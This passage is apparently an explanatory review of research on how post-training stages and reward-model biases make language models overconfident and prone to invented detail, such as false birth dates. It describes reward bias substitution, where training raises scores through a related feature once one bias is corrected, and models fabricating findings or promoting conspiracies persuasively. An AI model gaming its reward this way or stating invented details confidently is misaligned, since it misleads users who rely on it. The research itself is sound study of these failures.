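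Showing that leaderboards influence which models companies release would require internal records. The evidence would be cases where a company had two candidate models with about equal knowledge and chose the one that guessed more because its accuracy score was higher. Public results can't provide this evidence because companies rarely publish the scores of models they don't release.

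## Comparisons of models before and after each training stage

Some developers release a checkpoint after each stage of training. Researchers can put the same questions to the base model and to the versions produced by supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and compare each one's confidence with its accuracy. If a model first becomes overconfident after one of these stages, something in that stage probably caused it.

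An early example is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), which plotted confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal, where confidence matches accuracy, but the post-trained model's points did not. The plots cover only the start and end of post-training, so they can't show which stage made calibration worse.

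### Calibration over meanings

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so the probability the model assigns to that letter is a natural measure of its confidence. Confidence in free-form answers is harder to measure because the same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris.

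The theory applies to any way of grouping the answers. Grouping the Bils answers by full date separates March 22 from May 19, while grouping by year puts them together, so the same samples give low confidence in the date and high confidence in the year. Nakkiran and colleagues didn't compare levels of detail, but their definition would let researchers check calibration at each level.

To explain why base models should be calibrated, Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument about the pretraining loss from a single threshold to every level of confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when it can't reduce the loss by raising or lowering the probability of its top answers according to its confidence in them.

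This doesn't guarantee that pretraining finds every such adjustment. A model writes one word at a time, so to make all the Paris answers less likely, it needs some estimate, before it writes the first word, of how likely it is to answer Paris, though not of whether Paris is correct. The theory therefore predicts good calibration only where a base model can foresee its answer without reasoning first. That prediction assumes that pretraining doesn't miss easy improvements, which is plausible but unproven.

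The predictions held up in more than 650 evaluations on trivia, hard factual questions and maths, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, even the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered immediately. When they reasoned step by step on maths problems, they were underconfident. On school maths, for example, the most common answer was almost always right, but too few of the samples contained it. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

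Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and the version after supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated. The version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no reward model, was much worse calibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO does not. Under the theory, DPO removes the reason to expect good calibration but doesn't necessarily harm it.

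### Confident errors in the Tulu 3 series

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had each model write its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities was at least 0.95. For example, a wrong answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 counts, because their geometric mean is 0.956.

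Tulu 3, an openly documented series of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, was tested with 22,267 factual questions. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Version | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 96% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 92% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 21.29% | 2.79% | 88% |
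| After reinforcement learning | 24.62% | 3.83% | 87% |

Confident errors quadrupled at supervised fine-tuning, from 63 to 258. Preference training added 363 more, and reinforcement learning added another 231. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass an automatic right-or-wrong check, the kind of grading that Kalai and colleagues blame for guessing. The increase at that stage fits their argument but doesn't test it, since nobody trained a second version with a reward for declining to answer.

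Huang and colleagues also compared base and post-trained versions of five other models and found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after post-training. The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the size, because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The post-trained Qwen3-8B makes 1,768 confident errors in one table and 924 in another, on the same questions. One table also shows that post-training made the models less accurate, while another shows that it made most of them more accurate.

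### Whether supervised fine-tuning causes overconfidence

The two studies seem to disagree about supervised fine-tuning, in large part because they measured different things. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model was still fairly well calibrated, while the count by Huang and colleagues started to rise at that stage.

A model that answers confidently more often will make more confident errors, even if those answers are as accurate as before. Fine-tuning more than doubled the share of questions that the Tulu 3 model answered confidently, from 6.8% to 14.4%. If its confident answers had stayed as accurate as the base model's, confident errors would still have risen from 0.28% of all questions to about 0.6%. They rose further, to 1.16%, because the accuracy of confident answers also fell, from 96% to 92%.

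Even that drop doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model was overconfident, because 0.95 is an average per token. Answers in this series were about three tokens long, and a three-token answer can reach that average with a total probability of only 86% (0.95³). A calibrated model could therefore be right on 92% of such answers.

Fine-tuning also teaches a model a standard way to phrase its answers. Suppose a base model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "It's Paris" 30%, and the fine-tuned version gives "Paris" 90%. A measure based on tokens would show confidence rising by half, but a measure that groups answers by meaning would show no change, because both versions give a total of 90% to answers that mean Paris.

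The two studies agree about Mistral-7B, the only base model whose stages both examined, although they used slightly different later versions. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors fell from 0.84% to 0.06% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 2.99% after DPO. They attribute the fall to the fine-tuned model's longer answers, which were full sentences with filler words that have many possible alternatives and so lower the average confidence. With a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.95, the fine-tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (6.62% against 6.02%). By either measure, fine-tuning changed this model's calibration much less than preference training did.

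A third study, *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to fine-tuning. It tested checkpoints of Olmo 2, another open series, on trivia questions and found that every kind of post-training worsened calibration. It also averaged token probabilities, so changes in phrasing could account for some of this. The researchers then had the base model read the final model's answers and used the probabilities it gave them. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.21 to 0.03. The answers were identical, so the improvement came entirely from the base model's lower confidence. On a harder set of questions, the error fell only from 0.44 to 0.23, so a base model's confidence isn't always reliable.

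### Why preference training might do more harm

The loss that DPO minimises for each pair of answers offers one explanation:

loss = −log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here Δ is the increase in the preferred answer's log-probability since training began, minus the increase for the rejected answer, and β is a constant. If β is 0.1, the loss is 0.69 when Δ is 0, 0.31 when Δ is 10, and 0.13 when Δ is 20. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows but never reaches zero.

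The formula does not depend on whether the preferred answer is likely to be true. If a pair ranks "March 22, 1958" above "1958", training favours the full date even when the model has learned nothing about the day.

Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by training a post-trained Mistral-7B model with and without a cap on the gap. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training. After one pass through the preference data, it made 1,630 without the cap and 1,591 with it. After eight passes, it made 2,409 without the cap and 1,559 with it. The lack of a cap therefore does cause confident errors, but mainly when training continues for many passes.

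### Three methods from the same starting point

Successive checkpoints differ in their training data as well as their training method. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, reduced this confound by training three copies of Qwen3-4B on the same questions for the same number of steps. They trained one with supervised fine-tuning, one with reinforcement learning using binary rewards, and one with DPO.

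For classification questions, the researchers measured the probability of the chosen label. For trivia and maths, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

| Version | Accuracy, all seven tasks | Calibration error, all seven tasks | Calibration error, trivia without documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.255 |
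| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.050 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.191 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.172 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly gave the best calibration. It didn't make the model more accurate on the trivia questions, so the better calibration there didn't come from learning more facts. Xie and colleagues sorted these questions by confidence into ten equal groups. In the fifth group, the starting model was almost 100% confident and right 45% of the time. After fine-tuning, the model was 46% confident in its fifth group and right 44% of the time.

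According to the paper's abstract, reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable, but in this experiment both slightly reduced the calibration error. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that fine-tuning can repair poor calibration than of how a base model loses good calibration. The training data also included examples of judging whether an answer was correct, which is very close to what the trivia test measured. For trivia and maths, the rejected answer in each DPO pair was blank, whereas a rater would choose between two real answers.

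Reinforcement learning left the model with confidence close to either 0% or 100% on most trivia questions. Between the fifth and sixth groups, average confidence jumped from 1% to 96%, while accuracy rose only from 44% to 67%. This makes confidence hard to use for choosing a level of detail. A rule such as Ellinger and Groh's, which requires a minimum confidence before a model adds the day and month, needs reliable values between those extremes.

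The best method can also depend on when researchers measure confidence. For *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same maths problems. Before the model trained by reinforcement learning began to reason, its confidence was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve. After it had finished, taking a vote among only its most confident tenth of attempts raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%. These results concern long chains of reasoning, so they may not apply to a short factual question, such as someone's birthday.

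### The chat format and a model's own answers

Post-trained models usually receive questions in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's, so part of the apparent effect of training could come from the format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions with base and post-trained versions of six models. Training had a larger effect than the format. The average calibration error was 0.06 for the base versions, 0.19 for the post-trained versions without the chat format and 0.22 with it.

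The format mattered more when models wrote out their answers. When Huang and colleagues removed it, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B and from 637 to 108 for Llama 3 8B. The base versions made 63 and 18 such errors, respectively. The researchers conclude that changes to the models themselves explain most of the increase, but by these counts that is barely true for Mistral and false for Llama, where about 85% of the increase disappeared with the format.

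Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given an answer. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's and asked the post-trained models how confident they were that it was correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's message, depending on how they asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

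The researchers presented all four options for each question in turn, so the answers labelled as the model's own weren't necessarily ones it had chosen, and most were wrong. The label alone raised confidence, whether or not the answer was right. Confidence across the four options should add up to 100%, but it averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the assistant's, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

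When a system asks a model to check a detail it has just written, such as "March 22, 1958", the model may report too much confidence in it. Presenting the date as the user's suggestion should give a more realistic figure. The experiment doesn't show which training stage creates this bias, because it compared only base models with finished assistants and used the assistants to test whether confidence depends on who gave the answer.

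### Confidence in a word and detail in an answer

None of these studies measured whether answers became more specific from one stage to the next. Higher confidence doesn't imply more detail. Suppose a base model answers the Bils question with a full date 60% of the time and with just "1958" 40% of the time. Post-training could make it say "1958" nearly every time, which would reduce the detail, or make it settle on one full date, which would add unsupported detail. Either change would raise the model's confidence by concentrating probability on fewer answers.

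The test questions also leave little room for such a change, since most ask for a single name. Two people checked 500 confident errors by hand for Huang and colleagues, and classed only three as disagreements about the level of detail, such as giving Winston Churchill's birthplace as Woodstock instead of Blenheim Palace, which is in Woodstock. Almost all the others were plainly false, so the rise can't be explained by graders wrongly marking less specific answers as errors.

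The results affect how researchers can detect excess detail in post-trained models. Ellinger and Groh treat agreement between sampled answers as a sign of what a model has learned. But Huang and colleagues found that, among answers with at least 95% confidence, agreement hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Agreement scored 0.54 for a post-trained Mistral model and 0.52 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Post-training may therefore make consistent errors more common, such as Gemma's error about Harold Urey's birth year.

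The granularity studies described earlier tested either base models or finished assistants, not the checkpoints in between. Those checkpoints are public for Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, so researchers could ask each one for the same birth dates and record how often it gives a full date, only a year or no answer. They would need to use the same prompt for every checkpoint, because a base model copies the level of detail of the examples in its prompt.

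## What human raters and reward models prefer

If raters or reward models tend to favour full dates over years alone, preference training will push a model towards full dates. Researchers have looked for such biases in preference data and reward models, but most studied confident wording rather than level of detail.

### Changing one feature of an answer

A reward model's scores have no unit, so only the gap between two answers' scores matters. In the usual design, the gap gives the probability that a rater would prefer the first answer:

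P(first preferred) = σ(score of first − score of second)

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. A gap of 0 means a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%.

To test a reward model for a bias, researchers change one feature of an answer, keep the rest the same and record how the score changes. Putting "I think" in front of an answer is easy and leaves its facts unchanged. It is harder to make an answer vaguer without also changing its length, tone or facts.

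Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, dealt with this by having a language model rewrite each answer twice. The first rewrite strengthened a feature, such as vagueness, and the second removed it again. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so both texts in the comparison showed the effects of machine rewriting. They also asked people to judge a sample of the same pairs. A reward model is supposed to predict what people prefer, so a change in score is a fault only if people wouldn't agree with it.

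An audit takes little compute because it doesn't involve training a language model. It can reveal a bias in the scorer, but without that training it can't show how much of the bias a model would pick up.

### Words of doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, audited an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They asked it to score replies to questions about capital cities, using 30 phrasings that language models often produce:

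| Wording | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | "It's Nouakchott" | 4.03 |
| Words of certainty | "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" | 0.82 |
| Words of doubt | "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" | −1.86 |

Plain statements scored 5.89 points higher than answers with words of doubt. By the formula above, a rater would choose the plain statement more than 99% of the time. The reward model gave its highest scores to answers that, like a bare "March 22, 1958", made no comment on confidence. Words of certainty also lowered an answer's score, by more than three points.

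The human choices behind this reward model were much less lopsided. Zhou and colleagues searched the developers' preference data and found words of doubt in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Words of certainty appeared in 2.95% of the rejected texts and 2.72% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose answers with words of doubt 9% less often than plain answers and 8% less often than answers with words of certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt but not in favour of certainty.

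Even the bias against doubt is uncertain, because the raters compared whole answers that differed in many ways. Hedged answers may have lost because more of them were wrong. In another part of the study, nine chatbots answered multiple-choice questions, often with instructions to express their confidence. Answers containing words of doubt were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers containing words of certainty. If the preference data had a similar gap, raters who checked the facts would have rejected hedged answers more often even if they didn't mind the hedging.

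That objection doesn't apply to the reward model's scores, since only the wording changed. The model seems to have learned a strong rule from a weak pattern in its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a comparable exaggeration for five other features, including length and jargon. On their rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

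Zhou and colleagues also compared language models from successive stages of training. The base version of GPT-3 and a version with supervised fine-tuning used more words of doubt than words of certainty. The version that OpenAI had also trained on human preferences used more words of certainty, and Llama 2 shifted in the same direction between its base and chat versions. A bias against hedging would produce this shift. However, the reward model that Zhou and colleagues audited wasn't used to train either family, so the comparison can't directly link that reward model's bias to the shift.

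### Newer reward models and an attempted repair

Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since worked on removing known biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same OpenAssistant reward model alongside four recent ones, including the leader of a standard ranking called RewardBench 2. They wrote right and wrong answers in two ways, plainly ("The answer is...") and with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). They argue that a good scorer should rank the four versions like this:

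right and plain ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

Under the last step, a wrong answer with a warning is better than a wrong answer without one. All five reward models instead tended to score the one without a warning higher. This penalty for hedging also reduced their accuracy at picking right answers over wrong ones, by 22.6% on average when only the right answer contained a hedge.

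Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the penalty without retraining anything. Before a reward model computes a score, it turns the text into a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. With that direction scaled to length 1 and written as p, the repair subtracts whatever part of h lies along it:

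repaired h = h − (p · h)p

The repair reduced the penalty on hedged answers in all five reward models, and their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. After the repair, a reward model still scored plain answers above hedged ones on questions it had gotten right when neither answer had a hedge, but it scored hedged answers higher on questions it had gotten wrong. The blanket penalty had apparently obscured some information about which answers were reliable.

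The repair worked less well in a related test. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the label that a reward model scored highest correlated with accuracy. The full-strength repair raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had started with the highest correlation of the five models. Subtracting only half of the component left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation at 0.35. That model's higher scores for confident labels had been partly justified, and the full repair removed the justified part too.

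Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, had already found that reward models favour answers that state high confidence as a number. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and added lines such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2". The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher with a high number than with a low one, even if it was the worse of its pair. When the worse answer had the high number and the better answer had the low one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without the numbers.

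### Whether scorers favour detail

There is much less evidence on whether scorers favour more specific claims, and it points both ways.

*OffsetBias* (Park and colleagues, 2024), cited by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reported a "concreteness bias", meaning that models used as judges favour answers with concrete details. Such a bias would favour an answer with an exact date or an invented percentage.

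Bharadwaj and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They prepared a vague and a specific version of answers to 100 questions, mostly about research in language technology, and tried to keep the two about the same length. Four reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time on average, and their choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, also chose the vague version more often than people did. When the versions differed in jargon, the reward models chose the more technical one 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

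These results don't fit well with the idea that reward models simply reward precision. Their relevance to birth dates depends on what "vague" means. Under the instructions, the vague version was to be a high-level overview that sounded comprehensive by touching briefly on many aspects of the topic, and the specific version was to go deeper into the most relevant aspect. Neither set of instructions included anything about doubt. In one example, the question was how researchers have studied clarification questions, which a system asks when a request is unclear. The vague answer covered eight headings, from the aims of the research to its future, while the specific answer explained a few technical developments.

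The reward models therefore favoured broad coverage, which is different from favouring coarser answers. A coarse answer such as "1958" makes one claim, while the overview makes dozens. A preference for coverage could encourage invented details in short answers, such as the universities and years that three chatbots added to the title of Kalai's dissertation, but nobody has tested whether reward models score such answers higher.

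Layout may also explain part of the result. The vague answer in the example was a list of points with headings, and in a separate test the same reward models chose the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time. If the rewriting often turned vague answers into lists, the list format accounts for some of the apparent preference for vagueness.

The human judgments also have a weakness, because three of the researchers made them themselves, as the questions required expert knowledge. They mostly agreed with one another, but they had chosen scientific questions because they considered a preference for vague answers there a clear flaw. Independent experts might have been more tolerant of an overview.

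Both findings could be right if developers overcorrected. The four reward models were all trained on a collection that includes the *OffsetBias* data, which was built to counter biases like the one towards concreteness. Fein and colleagues found an example of how this can happen with length. The old OpenAssistant reward model favoured long answers to maths problems, whereas several newer ones, whose training data had been selected to remove that preference, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

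A simple, direct test would be to have reward models score "December 1, 1958", "1958" and "March 22, 1958" as answers to the question about Bils, and to repeat this for thousands of other people. A good reward model would rank the true date first, the year second and the false date last. None of these audits included such a comparison.

A reward model would probably struggle to tell a correct birthday from a wrong one, because it is also a language model with limited knowledge. If it hasn't learned Bils's birthday, it has no basis for scoring December 1 above March 22, and it will give both dates about the same score. If that score is higher than the score for the vaguer answer "1958", training will reward false dates as much as true ones.

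### How readers react to confident and detailed answers

Raters who don't know the correct answer and don't look it up can only judge a response by how it reads, so experiments on readers help to show what preference data is likely to reward.

Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people in the United States to imagine a trivia game in which an AI agent helps with obscure capital cities. Participants saw only the beginning of the agent's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on nearly 90% of replies that were plain statements or began with words of certainty, but only about 10% of those that began with words of doubt. People evidently treat an answer as certain unless something in it suggests otherwise. "1958" and "March 22, 1958" are both plain statements, so a reader would probably trust the day as much as the year.

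In a longer version of the game, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. For the first 20 rounds, the researchers varied how well Marvin's wording matched its accuracy. After that, the wording always matched.

| Marvin's wording in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers sounded certain | 76% | 86% |
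| Five right answers sounded doubtful | 66% | 98% |

Players who had always seen wording whose confidence matched its accuracy made good decisions 97% of the time overall. Excessive doubt did more harm at first than a few confident errors, but players recovered from it completely, whereas they did not recover from the errors within 30 rounds. The groups were small, and all players received immediate feedback, which people rarely get when they ask a chatbot for a birth date.

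Fluent writing can also make up for false content. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. The two systems differed in both fluency and accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how much each counts. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that in experiments by Liao and Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was plainly wrong.

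In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) analysed conversations in which US adults used ChatGPT to check claims about the climate. People found replies more credible when the replies scored higher on semantic richness, which is somewhat closer to specificity than fluency or friendliness is. But participants' characteristics, such as their age and acceptance of the scientific consensus, mattered more. The study also did not vary the replies experimentally, so people who asked better questions may have received richer replies and trusted them for other reasons.

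In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models argued for or against the theory, and both approaches changed people's beliefs substantially. Participants rated the models that promoted a conspiracy theory as more informative than the ones that debunked it, and came away with more trust in AI.

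Earlier research cited by Costello and colleagues suggests that language models persuade people mainly by supplying a lot of relevant evidence. Their own results are consistent with this, because models were far less persuasive when arguing for conspiracy theories if their instructions allowed only accurate information. Much of their persuasiveness had presumably come from false or misleading claims. But the instruction may also have changed the conversations in other ways, and the researchers didn't compare exact claims with rough ones.

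*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Claude summarised one of Illingworth's papers as proof that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change, which didn't examine memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth writes that a number like 27% makes a sentence "feel checked", and noticed the error only because the paper was familiar. One anecdote can't show how often readers fall for such details, but it does show why a rater might reward them. Checking "27%" requires finding the paper, and "poetry may help memory" would have looked like a weaker answer despite being just as false.

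The most direct evidence about detail is Yaniv and Foster's experiment with estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations. Most people preferred the narrow estimate even though they knew it was wrong, and a rater who doesn't know the true figure has even less reason to choose the broad one. However, "1958" is a far more useful answer than "50–300", so raters might judge it more favorably.

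### How much of a bias reaches the trained model

Suppose an audit did find that a reward model scores full dates above years. The effect on a trained model would depend on two other things, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, set out mathematically. Reinforcement learning with a reward model usually has two aims: to raise the score and to keep the model close to its starting point. A number called β sets the balance between them. In theory, the best trained model gives each answer this probability:

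new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(score ÷ β)

Say the reward model gives any full date one point more than "1958", and the starting model always gives one or the other. The share of full dates after training would then be:

| Full dates before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 5% | 13% | 74% |

The reward model's bias is identical in all four cases, so an audit would give the same result each time. The table also shows that the size of the gap between scores matters, as well as which answer scores higher. Doubling every score leaves every ranking unchanged but has the same effect on the trained model as halving β.

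Evidence from real training is mixed on how much of a reward model's bias passes to the language model. Leng and colleagues compared models before and after preference training and found that the later versions stated high confidence far more often. To test whether the reward model was responsible, they fine-tuned one to score high confidence above low confidence on the better answer of each pair, and below it on the worse answer. For both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, training with this corrected reward model led to better calibration than training with the original on the same prompts. Only the reward model differed, so its bias must have affected the trained models' stated confidence.

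Leng and colleagues also tried leaving the reward model alone and adjusting its scores during training:

adjusted score = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

The score here is for the answer without its confidence statement. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points to the model's reward if the answer scores one point above average, and subtracts 0.8 points if it scores one point below. This method also improved calibration. But both methods use the reward model's score as a substitute for truth, so a false birth date that scored well would earn extra points for being stated with confidence.

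Lamparth and colleagues found no such effect when they trained Llama 3.2 3B with an uncorrected reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, which was one of those that penalised hedges in the audit by Fein and colleagues. After 600 steps, the model's stated confidence was about the same as before. This doesn't contradict Leng and colleagues, because Llama 3.2 3B had already been through post-training, which may have raised its confidence, and it stated an average confidence of 80% at the start. Skywork-Llama-8B also had the best match between confidence and correctness in Fein and colleagues' audit, so it may have pushed the model towards higher confidence less than other reward models would.

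### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when developers correct a reward model for a single bias. They repeated the training with a penalty for length, subtracting up to 8 points for every 100 tokens, and ran each setting four times. The results for no penalty and for the strongest one were:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
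|---|---|---|
| Average length of a response | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because when training can no longer raise the score through one feature, it does so through a related one.

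A length penalty could plausibly raise a model's stated confidence by discouraging hedges. The strongest penalty deducts 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge, on top of whatever the reward model already deducts for hedging. But stated confidence rose by only four percentage points, too small a rise to explain the fifteen-point fall in trivia accuracy. The penalty may have reduced accuracy in another way, for example by discouraging the model from working towards an answer before giving it. The researchers didn't measure whether the shorter answers were more or less specific.

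They also prove that no audit on a fixed set of answers can rule out this kind of failure, even if the auditors know the true quality of every answer. The proof describes four starting models that share the same reward model, correction and audit data, so their audit scores are identical. After training, one model has only improved, another has improved but picked up a new bias, a third has swapped one bias for another without improving, and the fourth has got worse because the correction went too far. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to examine the answers models give after training with the original and the corrected scores, and measure features other than the one they corrected.

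Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found that none reported all of this evidence. They retested Fein and colleagues' method for correcting length bias by generating many answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. The selected answers were better for four of the five reward models and worse for the fifth. The correction for hedging hasn't been tested this way, and Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with any of their corrected reward models.

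The same gap affects the attempt by Bharadwaj and colleagues to stop reward models from preferring vague answers. They took 1,000 pairs from existing preference data, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer in each pair vaguer, and fine-tuned the reward models on the edited pairs. Afterward, the models chose the vague version less often, by about 30 percentage points, and agreed with people more often.

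But those training pairs teach a reward model to give general answers lower scores, whether or not the details in the other answer are true. A correction that improves answers to research questions could therefore also lower the score of "1958" relative to "March 22, 1958". Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the corrected reward models only on a fixed set of answers. To find out whether the correction encourages false detail, someone would have to train one language model with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, ask both for birth dates, and count how many full dates each gives and how many are wrong.

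## Whether models register what they do not know

When ChatGPT gave "March 22, 1958" as Mark Bils's date of birth, its internal activity may have marked the day as more doubtful than the year without affecting the answer. If so, training only has to connect that existing signal to the choice of words. But there may have been no such signal, in which case the remedy is to teach the model more facts or to check its answers from outside.

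To test whether a model registers what it does not know, researchers check whether a score, such as the model's reported confidence, is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. They often report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the score is no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly. AUROC does not measure calibration, so a model that reported 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one would get a 1.

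### Asking the model

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested two kinds of self-evaluation in models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of them base models.

In the first, the model answers a question. The researchers then show it the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability it gives to "True", which they call P(True). On a mix of trivia, story completion, arithmetic, school maths and coding, the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right more often than its answers in general. Its ratings improved when the prompt also included several of its other answers to the same question. For the question about Bils, the prompt would list March 22, May 19 and August 15 together.

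The second measure, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", needs no proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, what share of the model's sampled answers would be right. After training only on trivia, this output helped separate the maths and coding problems the model could solve from those it couldn't, though its percentages were poorly calibrated on those problems. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document with relevant information.

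P(IK) may partly measure how hard a question is for any model. For example, a low P(IK) for a question about an obscure economist's birthday would probably be right for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's.

### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signal inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, few of which are active at once. When they asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, one component was active mostly on names the model could recall facts about, and another mostly on names it couldn't, such as the made-up player "Wilson Brown" or the film "20 Angry Men".

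Strengthening the unknown-name component made the smaller chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that component's influence made the model decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name component led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown. Ferrando and colleagues had found both components in the base model, so pretraining already produced a marker of unfamiliarity, which post-training apparently used.

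In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how signals like these combine in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They followed which features (patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning) strengthened or weakened others on the way to an answer. When a user asks which sport someone plays, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
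2. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, activates "unknown name" features. These strengthen the default, and the model apologises and declines.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

The process can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Some of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Apparently his name was familiar enough to weaken the refusal, and the model then produced a plausible title.

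The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features in the question about Karpathy, it eventually declined to answer. These features therefore influence whether the model answers.

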